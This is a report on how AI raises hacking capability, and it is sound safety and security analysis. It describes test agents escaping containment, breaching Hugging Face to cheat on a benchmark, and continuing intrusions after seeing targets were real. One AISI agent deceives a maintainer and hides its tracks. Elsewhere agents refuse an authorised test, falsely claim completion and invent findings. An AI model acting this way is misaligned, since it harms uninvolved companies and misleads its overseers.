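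RAND's trial suggests that novices gain more from AI, as does a much larger experiment outside hacking. In *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026) randomly gave some of 673 German IT apprentices access to AI. Access raised their performance by 26 to 31 points on tasks beyond their training, and the gains tended to be larger on tasks that apprentices did worst on without AI. The experiment shows that AI can help people do technical work they haven't been taught, but it doesn't compare beginners with experts, because all the participants were apprentices.

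Apprentices who knew more about AI generally gained more. Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in their contest among players with little hacking knowledge. Of those with much experience of using AI, 91% solved several challenges, while 85% of those with little AI experience solved one or none. A novice at hacking may therefore gain a lot if they are already good with AI.

But these groups were small, and the players with AI experience may also have known more about hacking than they reported. The measure of AI experience was how many security challenges a player had previously solved with AI, so it partly reflects practice at hacking.

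Records of real misuse suggest that technical skill now matters less than it used to. Guru and colleagues scored 832 banned accounts on how much risk they posed with AI's help. The correlation between technical skill and the rest of the score was only 0.28, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation. The score doesn't measure uplift, because nobody knows what these people would have done without AI. It also depends on which accounts Anthropic caught and on Claude's judgement of how skilled each user was. The weak correlation therefore casts doubt on the idea that only experts benefit, but it can't show that novices gain more.

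Much of the disagreement over whether novices or experts gain more from AI goes away once we consider what the model can do alone. Uplift in percentage points is largest for a person who would probably fail without help and succeed with it. If an agent can complete an attack on its own 90% of the time, a novice's chance of success might rise from 5% to 90%, and an expert's from 70% to 95%. If the agent gets stuck halfway and needs someone to suggest another route, the expert may gain more, going from 30% to 65% while the novice goes from 0% to 5%.

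RAND's easiest chain resembles the first case, though with weaker AI. Yu and colleagues' network may resemble the second, since the unattended agent never got inside. Their trial included no true beginners and they don't report gains by experience level, so the trial is inconclusive on this point. If this explanation is right, experts gain most on the hardest targets that a given model can help with, and novices catch up on those targets when the next model can handle them alone. Novices would add many attacks on poorly protected systems, but experts with AI would remain the greater danger to well-protected ones.

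### Refusals and time limits

Refusals affected some results much more than others. Half of the AI users in RAND's trial had requests refused, and 40% of those, or about one in five of all the AI users, had to follow up three or more times. The trial therefore measured the uplift from AI with its safeguards on. RAND says the refusals made participants less efficient, so the uplift might have been larger without them, but RAND didn't test this.

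In Tang and colleagues' contest, players with little or no experience of using AI for security made up just over half of the group, but their logs contained 91% of the refusals and similar safety errors. If the same is true of real attackers, refusals may mostly deter those with the least experience.

Yu and colleagues largely avoided this problem by picking a model that rarely refuses. Their effect was much larger than RAND's partly for that reason, and partly because they used a newer model, an agent instead of a chatbot, and more experienced participants. The two trials differed in all four ways at once, so nobody can say how much each contributed. RAND's figure may be the better guide to how much a restricted chatbot helped an amateur in 2025, and Yu and colleagues' figure to how much a permissive agent helps a professional in late 2026.

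A time limit can hide uplift or exaggerate it. Participants in both trials had eight hours. If a novice with AI needs twelve hours for a hard attack, the trial records a failure and no uplift. But if testers without AI would have got inside on the second day, the trial records a 50-point advantage in success when the real benefit of AI was saving a day. A patient criminal may have weeks to spend on one company, so some of the measured uplift may reflect faster attacks rather than new abilities. Speed still matters because a faster attacker can try more companies.

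More time also lets people learn to use the tool. One of Tang and colleagues' players had no hacking experience, but kept asking the assistant to explain things and used the answers in new requests. This player had the second-highest score among the complete beginners and said that the assistant had made it possible to solve several challenges. An eight-hour trial of a new kind of tool leaves little time for such learning and may miss most of it.

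It is also getting harder to find people who can work normally without AI. If nearly all penetration testers use it, a control group without it would be working in an unfamiliar way and may do worse than it would have a few years ago. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) instead compares two AI models. It randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and had them spend eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

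A hacking trial could use the same design to test whether each new model makes attackers noticeably more capable than existing models do, which is often the practical question for a developer. But a series of small improvements could each look harmless and still add up to a large one, so researchers would also need to compare new models occasionally with an old model or with no AI at all.

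## How do AI agents perform against real networks?

Most results so far come from networks built to be attacked. Evidence about working networks comes from authorised tests and from a series of accidents in 2026, when agents being tested got into the systems of companies that weren't involved.

### Ten professionals and an agent on a university network

*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports what it describes as the first comprehensive comparison of AI agents and human professionals on a real network. They tested the computer science network of a large research university, which had about 8,000 machines. Seven of its twelve sections could be reached from the internet, and the other five only through the university's private connection. The agents and the professionals all started with an ordinary student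 account.

The researchers recruited ten security professionals, paid each $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They also tested six existing agents and their own new agent, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model assigns tasks to other agents and a separate module checks their findings. They ran ARTEMIS once with GPT-5 and once with a mixture of models, mostly from Anthropic and OpenAI. They scored each finding on its severity and on how hard it was to discover and exploit.

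| Place out of 15 | Participant | Valid findings | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best professional | 13 of 13 | 111.4 |
| 2 | ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 of 11 | 95.2 |
| 3 | Second-best professional | 8 of 8 | 90.0 |
| 7 | ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 of 11 | 53.2 |
| 11 | Codex, GPT-5 | 4 of 7 | 38.6 |
| 14 | CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 4 of 7 | 23.6 |
| 15 | CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 of 5 | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals. The researchers designed both the agent and the scoring system. But this version also ranked second on severity alone and third on number of valid findings, so its high overall rank doesn't depend much on how they weighted the points.

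The other agents did much worse. Claude Code and another system refused the task, and a third stalled while surveying the network, so all three found nothing. Codex reported that it was finished in under 20 minutes. Benchmark scores would not have predicted these differences. GPT-5 solved 48.6% of Cybench's puzzles with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a simpler scaffold, but on the university's network it scored almost three times as many points with ARTEMIS as with CyAgent.

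#### Cost and mistakes

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, about the same as a professional's average pay. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional, according to the study's abstract, but the $18 version came seventh and almost half of its findings were invalid. Neither the $59 nor the $18 includes the wages of the researcher who watched every session and could end it at any time.

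False alarms were ARTEMIS's clearest weakness. It once reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at the screen would have noticed at once. By comparison, 69 of the 71 findings the professionals submitted were valid.

ARTEMIS also had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take control of a Windows machine through a web page. ARTEMIS reported two minor faults on the same page and moved on without finding it. However, both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the professionals got into. Modern browsers wouldn't display the server's login page, but ARTEMIS didn't need a browser.

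The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four vulnerabilities that people had found but it had missed. With the hints, it found each one at least once, so it had apparently failed to notice them rather than lacked the skill to exploit them. This matches Yu and colleagues' finding that a stuck agent can accomplish much more when a person redirects it.

The test was more realistic than a simulation in most ways, but not in its defences, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. Each version of ARTEMIS had only one run, so the difference between their results could partly be luck. The models also date from 2025, so the ranking is weak evidence of what an agent could do on the same network now.

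Vendors' results from live systems need more caution. XBOW reached the top of HackerOne's leaderboard in 2025 by finding vulnerabilities in real companies' software, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many targets it tried without finding anything.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark that requires working exploits, on two models with their safeguards off. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was an unreleased research model of similar size that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The research model did most of what followed. The agents were supposed to be sealed off from the internet.

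According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got out by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied their machines with software. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the solutions to their test tasks, and they broke in to cheat. They used credentials that users had accidentally exposed online and vulnerabilities in Hugging Face's own systems.

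Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the company's production workers, which process users' datasets. Less than 13 hours after reaching the first worker, they had administrative access across several groups of machines. They downloaded four private code repositories, collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and internal messaging, and copied some private data into public repositories. One agent proposed a change to Hugging Face's source code, but nobody merged or released it.

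Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports that Hugging Face later counted about 17,600 actions. The campaign lasted about four and a half days, and the agents spent about two and a half of those inside Hugging Face.

#### Who noticed

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. An AI-assisted system for spotting unusual activity raised the alarm, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Hugging Face cut off the intruder on 13 July, reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On 20 July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own tests after a separate alert about agents attacking its internal systems.

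OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In May, agents in training had begun leaving messages for one another on the same internal service, and some had reached the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but they advised that the run could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service, and investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but the agents found a new way out the next day.

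OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data. It also found that the agents used an account at another online service for storage and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, though they didn't compromise Modal itself.

### The AISI evaluation

Later that month, agents in an AISI test acted against real people. AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by having seven models try to solve them, in a total of 122 runs. It had given the agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

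In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because the runs weren't independent, as some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also sent other people messages and files, some of which were malicious.

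AISI's security team noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, because data was leaving a test system through a network that hides the source of traffic. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has found no real-world harm from the behaviour, although some actions had limited effects. But it says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being alert.

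### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and described the review in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In August the company found a fourth incident among runs that the review had missed.

All four began with capture-the-flag tasks that the testing company Irregular had built. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But a misconfiguration had left the internet connection open.

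| Model | What it reached | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | Systems belonging to third parties | It attacked them after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company that shared its fictional target's name, including a database with several hundred rows of live data | It continued after recognising that the company was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed a malicious package it had published, and then one security company's live database | The package registry removed the package within about an hour |
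| Internal research model | One company's online application and cloud account, after scanning about 9,000 targets | It stopped after recognising a real company |

The Opus 4.7 incident did the most damage that Anthropic identified in its first three cases. Over four runs, the model took credentials, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the Mythos 5 case, the 15 systems probably all belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them, so the package may not have reached any ordinary users.

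Nobody noticed these intrusions at the time. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected anything, although the earliest of the first three incidents dated from April. Anthropic later widened its search to about 481 million records and found no other case of similar or greater severity.

### Meta and Google

Less is known about the other two developers' incidents. On 5 August Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a cybersecurity test. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular and said the model had exploited a security vulnerability at the other company, according to a statement that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) quotes from CNN. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta was still investigating and had promised a full account. It is unclear what data the model obtained, if any.

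Google's Gemini got into three companies in May, also during a test that Irregular ran. Google confirmed the intrusions in September, and Willison describes them as the first known breakout by Google's AI. In at least one case the agent guessed passwords, which may not have taken much skill. It is unclear how Google discovered the intrusions or what harm they did.

Irregular was involved in the incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google, so these shouldn't count as three independent signs that models tend to break out. A similar mistake in one supplier's test setups could expose several developers' models to the internet at about the same time. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, had to break through a barrier.

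### What the accidents show about ability

These incidents show, as simulations couldn't, that agents can break into real companies' systems without anyone directing them to the target or choosing the next step, and sometimes without the company noticing. Nobody had asked the agents to attack a real company, and the humans involved had made no effort to help them succeed.

The difficulty varied a lot. Anthropic says its models used basic methods in the first three incidents, such as exploiting weak passwords, and found no complex vulnerabilities. A fixed program could have carried out some of those steps, but it couldn't have moved from one to the next. The Mythos 5 agent spent most of its session working around obstacles to publishing a single package. At Hugging Face, the agents discovered new flaws and combined them with stolen credentials over several days, which is much closer to the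 work of a skilled team.

The Hugging Face attack is also the best evidence so far about how agents perform against a defended target. Nobody was monitoring AISI's ranges, whereas Hugging Face detected the attack and expelled the agents. But they entered on a Saturday and didn't lose access until Monday, which gave them more than enough time to copy code and credentials. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone on staff within minutes "any day of the week", which suggests that the weekend slowed its response.

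The case shows less about what one agent can do alone, because agents in separate test runs shared credentials and methods, and some repeated an attack that another had worked out. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model closest to what customers could use, played a smaller part. One Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face machine by reproducing another agent's method, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get wider access.

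#### Why there is no success rate

The incidents don't provide a success rate for agents attacking real companies. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about 0.004%, but this would be a success rate only if the agent had attacked a real company in every run. Most runs may have contained no such attempt, and a review for serious break-ins won't count every failed attempt.

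Anthropic's research model looked at about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's systems. That company was probably much easier to attack than most, because an agent that can choose among thousands of targets will tend to get into the weakest. The result is therefore poor evidence about how a particular well-run company would fare, but better evidence about opportunistic crime, where attackers also break into whichever company they can.

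Agents attacked other targets by chance. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because its name matched that of a fictional one. Hugging Face comes closest to a target an intruder would pick deliberately, since the agents wanted something they thought it held. But it is a single company, and agents may have tried and failed to get into others. OpenAI mentions various unsuccessful attempts during the same incident.

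AISI's count is more useful because staff reviewed all 122 runs and recorded failures too. The most serious attempts failed, mainly because a person didn't trust a stranger's code. But AISI counted unauthorised actions, not attempts to break into networks, so its count doesn't give a success rate for intrusions either.

The true number could also be higher, because some incidents may have gone undetected. Hugging Face was the only victim known to have detected the intrusion on its own, and Anthropic's first search of its records missed one of the four cases.

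Every model whose set-up is known ran without the filters that developers put on public versions, as did the models in AISI's tests on Zero Energy. None of the incidents was a deliberate attack by a person, so records of deliberate attacks are a better guide to what criminals can achieve.

### How the developers explain it

OpenAI attributes the intrusion to models that were trying too hard to complete their task. It says that persistence is generally useful but can make misaligned behaviour worse. It also says that the model mainly responsible was a prototype it never intended to release. AISI gives a similar explanation for its own incident and accepts part of the blame. In some runs, mistaken instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its intended scope. But agents also went beyond their scope in some runs where they had everything they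 needed.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's values, because Claude had been told that everything it encountered was simulated and seemed to believe it. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic withdrew much of this explanation. It now says that the models reasoned in a biased way about whether their targets were real and pursued the task recklessly.

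The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly described the systems as real in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model mentioned that possibility more often but was about as likely to continue. It abandoned its original plan only when the text explicitly stated that the target was a live system on the public internet.

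The research model's decision to stop, which Anthropic cited in July as a hopeful sign that newer models behave better, looks less reassuring after similar tests. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from shortly before that point, the model backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took a severely harmful action in roughly 30% of runs, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. It is uncertain how the newer models would behave on the real internet, because their output described the setting as a likely simulation before they did any harm.

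These explanations matter more to the developers than to anyone judging the threat from attackers. A criminal would tell the agent to attack a real company, and whether the agent treats the company as real makes little difference to the victim.

### Outside criticism and California's lawsuit

Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, argued that the OpenAI case was more about containment than about a new kind of attacker, and that security basics still decide the outcome. His argument about basics fits Anthropic's cases well, since better passwords would have stopped some of the intrusions, but it fits Hugging Face less well because the company could not have installed a fix for a flaw that nobody had reported.

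Others objected to how the developers ran their tests and what they disclosed. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026), in a letter about Meta's incident, called such misconfigurations unacceptable and asked for federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, contrasted Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short one, though OpenAI later published a long technical report. On 3 August a coalition of 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). But Hugging Face's chief executive told reporters that he saw no malicious intent (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

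California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. Bonta argues that this makes OpenAI a "public nuisance" under state law, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

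*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline partly supports this. By 5 July its staff knew that agents in a cyber test had taken over an internal service, and two days later the tests resumed. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. In its defence, it had fixed the flaws it knew about, and the agents escaped through a different one. But OpenAI knew its agents had already found one unknown flaw, so it had good reason to expect them to look for another.

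## What have criminals and states done with AI agents?

Criminals and government hackers have been ordering AI agents to carry out attacks since at least 2025. Nobody had given such orders to the agents that got into Hugging Face and other companies in 2026. Most of what is publicly known about criminal and government use of agents comes from AI developers and from security companies, which sometimes find an attacker's own server open to the internet.

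The campaigns that have been described in detail are unusual. According to ITPro's *Anthropic warns AI is helping lower the bar for up-and-coming hackers*, 67% of the 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026 used AI to write malware. Only 7%, about 58 accounts, used it to help move between machines inside a network.

### GTG-1002

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign in which an AI agent did most of the hacking. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. The group attacked about thirty organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins, or roughly one target in seven if that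 means four or five.

The operators named a target, and several copies of Claude then surveyed it, looked for vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, tested stolen passwords and sorted through the data they found. People approved the start of the actual attack, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the target's systems, and which data to take. MSSP Alert, a trade news site, puts the number of human decisions at four to six per hacking attempt.

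In one example, the agent worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. In another, the agent spent two to six hours going through a database, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes reviewing the results. The operator's share of the time was therefore between about 1% and 14%. Anthropic estimated a higher share for the whole campaign, 10% to 20% of the total effort, with the model doing the rest. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests but did not publish the calculation.

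Such a percentage is hard to interpret because an ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work if we count actions, and one human decision can matter more than a thousand automatic steps. The decisions that people kept for themselves are more informative, and they make GTG-1002 a clear case of a supervised agent.

The operators also had to check the agent's claims, because Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

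#### Doubts about the report

Some outside experts were sceptical. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no technical indicators, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that other companies could use to look for the same group. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else did. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people to get open models regulated.

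Beaumont's objection was fair. Anthropic said it had informed the victims and the authorities, but that doesn't let anyone else check its account. Its next big report on misuse, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), does list indicators for several groups. Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that independent testers have watched agents complete long attacks, though they used newer models. And a handful of successes in thirty attempts, with people approving the important steps, is not extraordinary for the models of 2025. LeCun's accusation concerned Anthropic's motives and doesn't show that any particular finding was wrong.

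GTG-1002 mostly used open-source security tools, as Anthropic pointed out, so the techniques weren't new. Because the company could see only what the group did with Claude, it couldn't rule out that people did more of the work elsewhere.

### Google's reports from April to September 2026

Mitchell (2026), in *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats*, reports that as of April 2026 Google had not yet widely observed mass attacks run entirely by agents.

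In May, Google's threat intelligence group reported its first case of criminals with a zero-day exploit where it believes a model helped to find the flaw and write the code. The exploit got around the two-factor login of a popular administration tool, though the attacker still needed a valid password (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026).

Google had "high confidence" in this because of the code, which contained many explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and an invented severity score. These are good evidence that a model wrote the code, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw. Google adds that the flaw was a contradiction in the program's logic, which models are good at spotting and conventional scanners tend to miss. A skilled person could also have spotted it.

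The criminals planned to use the exploit on many targets at once. Google says its discovery may have prevented this, while SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that errors in the criminals' implementation probably interfered. There are no known victims, and the criminals used AI to prepare the attack, not to carry it out.

According to the same Google report, hackers with suspected links to China used two agent tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity company. The tools surveyed the targets and looked for vulnerabilities with little human direction. Google did not report a break-in.

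#### Credentials in under six hours

In September, Google described an attack that clearly succeeded. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), an attacker, probably after money, broke into an organisation's cloud systems and built a group of agents there from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours. They handled errors without an operator, and their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own internet addresses.

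Investigators from Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, traced this campaign, so the evidence for it is stronger than a guess based on code style. But the attacker had broken in before assembling the agents. The case therefore shows how fast agents can work once inside, and provides little evidence about whether they could have broken in themselves.

Google also said in September that it had not seen fully autonomous attack pipelines used against real targets. One group with alleged links to China had tried to build an automated system for the early stages of an intrusion, and Google disabled the accounts and other assets the group was using.

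State-linked groups were also using AI for simpler tasks. Cybersecurity Dive lists a Chinese-linked group that used models to profile valuable targets and an Iranian-linked one that used them to write and translate deceptive messages. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, said it was now safe to assume that all such attackers used AI in some way. That may well be true, but using AI in some way could mean anything from translating an email to running a break-in.

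### Anthropic's cases of 2026

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In most of its cyber cases, agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data. Anthropic says this way of working, which it first documented with GTG-1002, had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

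In the most serious espionage case, a Russian-speaking group called GTG-20006 targeted more than twenty organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, and took email from at least eight. It also stole over 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Its activity fits that of Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group. GTG-20006 used AI at every stage. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote and retested the malware until it was no longer detected.

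Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it, worked on a larger scale. One of them broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one large theft of login tokens, which took about 34 hours, AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, an attacker used a single stolen token to gain full control of the victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

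A third group, GTG-10007, targeted about fifty organisations. Two of its operators were undergraduates at a Chinese university. The group took student data from an education company, gained access to a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' records from a Southeast Asian government agency. It also ran agents around the clock to look for new vulnerabilities, and one workflow produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own laboratory to confirm several zero-days in a security product.

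In another case, a single French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks in the spring of 2026. The activist got into at least four websites through a previously undocumented flaw and took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform.

Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The cases of the lone activist and the undergraduates partly support this, although one of the students had interned at a security company. Midnight Blizzard and ShinyHunters carried out large intrusions long before they had agents. None of the cases has a comparison group, so we can't tell how much the same people would have managed without AI. The cases do show that agents have helped attackers steal real data from many organisations, which was less certain after GTG-1002.

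### Many targets at once

In several campaigns in the second half of 2026, attackers used publicly available agent tools, made for penetration testers, against large numbers of targets. In August, attackers broke into organisations that used PaperCut, an Australian print management program. Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) reports that the campaign targeted hundreds of organisations and that the attackers used language models to test known vulnerabilities and compile lists of targets.

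#### The Cairn campaign

The best figures come from a campaign that began on 25 September. Over the following weeks, a security researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker use a tool called Cairn to break into websites, according to *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites, mainly online stores, and broke into sites belonging to over 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins.

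That is a success rate of about 8%, though the first number counts sites and the second counts companies. Records of real attacks rarely give a success rate, because they mostly leave out failures. This one applies to the sites the hacker picked, which may have been easier targets than average.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* that the AI cost about $5,000. That is roughly $4 per site and $50 per successful breach. A credential-stuffing bot costs far less per attempt, but it gets in only where someone has reused a stolen password. At $4 a site, an attacker can afford to have an agent look for weaknesses at a shop that no skilled intruder would bother with.

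Forlini writes that the agents needed no work from the hacker after launch. Breaking into a company's website does not necessarily give an attacker control of the company, and Reuters could not determine whether the breaches led to data theft, according to EconoTimes' *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *AI Platform Cairn Abused to Hack Over 100 Organizations* that at least three groups had used Cairn, some for financial theft.

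#### Three attackers in Japan

In October, the security company TrendAI examined three exposed servers that attackers had used against organisations in Japan. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) summarises TrendAI's findings. The servers held target lists, logs and command histories, which showed more about how the work was divided than a victim's records would.

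One attacker used CyberStrikeAI, an open-source tool that divided the work among 44 agents, from surveying the target to taking data and writing reports. In what TrendAI calls validation activity, the agents checked whether suspected weaknesses were real in at least 19 organisations, 16 of them in Japan. Each organisation was the subject of a report in the same format.

On the second server, a person led the attack and used a language model to plan it and build tools. The campaign lasted 24 days. In one intrusion, the attacker got in through a server that still had its default login and took land and business records, Windows credentials and email. The third attacker used AI only to develop tools and scripts, and is thought to have run at least six campaigns between January and October.

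A person with an AI assistant, not the 44 agents, therefore carried out the clearest theft of the three. This is only one comparison, and most of the agents' activity fell within a short period, but it is a reason not to treat the number of agents as a measure of success. TrendAI says the attackers were still "looking for unlocked doors" and that AI let them try many more at once.

#### Instructions without an attack

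In the summer of 2026, Symantec, another security company, ran a honeypot that looked like an unprotected AI service. Some attackers look for such services so that they can run their agents on somebody else's model at the owner's expense. When one of them tried to use the decoy this way, Symantec received the agent's full instructions, as Poireault (2026) describes in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*.

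The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools for jobs such as finding targets, stealing databases and installing software that mines cryptocurrency. Symantec found no new techniques among them but saw the combination as the important change, because an operator could give the agent a goal and leave it to work.

This is strong evidence of what the attacker wanted but not of what the agent could do. An agent with permission to take 100,000 actions might still get stuck after fifty, and Symantec had no success rate to report because the honeypot didn't run the tools.

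### Google's November report

In November, Google reported a fully autonomous pipeline in use, two months after saying that it had seen none. The report is another edition of its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), subtitled "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". According to Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Google believes the report describes the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish with no person involved.

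Researchers found a system they called exploit_agent on an exposed server. It monitored widely used web software for security updates, worked out which flaw each update fixed, wrote an exploit and tried it on sites that hadn't installed the update. The server also held victims' data, along with scripts for exploring networks, guessing passwords and keeping access to hacked websites. One script removed the hidden access that rival attackers had left.

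The victims' data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, so Google thinks a Russian-speaking attacker probably built or ran the system, but it named no group or state. Google also didn't disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked (Matthews, 2026, *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*). The same report mentions attacks using Cairn on targets including the American aerospace sector, and a tool based on another open-source system, PentAGI, that scanned organisations across Asia.

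A system like exploit_agent is dangerous mainly because it is fast. Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, told Information Age that an update becomes public on release but protects only those who have installed it. If an attacker can turn an update into an exploit within hours, a company that installs updates once a month is exposed for most of that month.

### Was it the first?

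Kelli Vanderlee, a senior analyst at Google, told Information Age that one case was the first example "that we identified" of attackers using models to automate finding a vulnerability, writing an exploit and using it to gain access. Her claim covers the attack only up to entry, and a person may have decided what to do with each victim afterwards.

The claim is also limited to what Google had found. JadePuffer, the ransomware operation that Happe and colleagues attribute entirely to a language model, dates from July. The Cairn campaign began in September and apparently needed no help after launch. WannaCry had already gone from entry to ransom note without a human operator in 2017, though it used no language model.

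#### What investigators could see

It is hard to prove that no person intervened in an attack. Google could read exploit_agent's code to see whether it waited for approval before attacking. The code shows that the system could run unattended, but not that nobody stepped in on a particular day. Stolen data on the server shows that the operator had victims, but the server also held other tools, so the data alone can't show whether exploit_agent obtained it without help. Costello was suitably careful, describing what the attacker's system was set up to do and calling the result an "attempted break-in".

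With GTG-1002, by contrast, Anthropic could see the model's requests and responses in detail, including where people approved the next step, but not what those people did with other software. Neither company had the complete record that AISI has when it tests an agent on its own range.

#### Who counts as being in the loop

Somebody built exploit_agent, paid for its models and presumably decided which software it should watch. Mancini (2026) reports in The Hill that Google says the threat has reached "Stage 5", at which AI carries out several stages of an attack with at least one human operator involved. That seems to contradict the statement that no human was in the loop, unless the operator starts the system and then leaves it alone.

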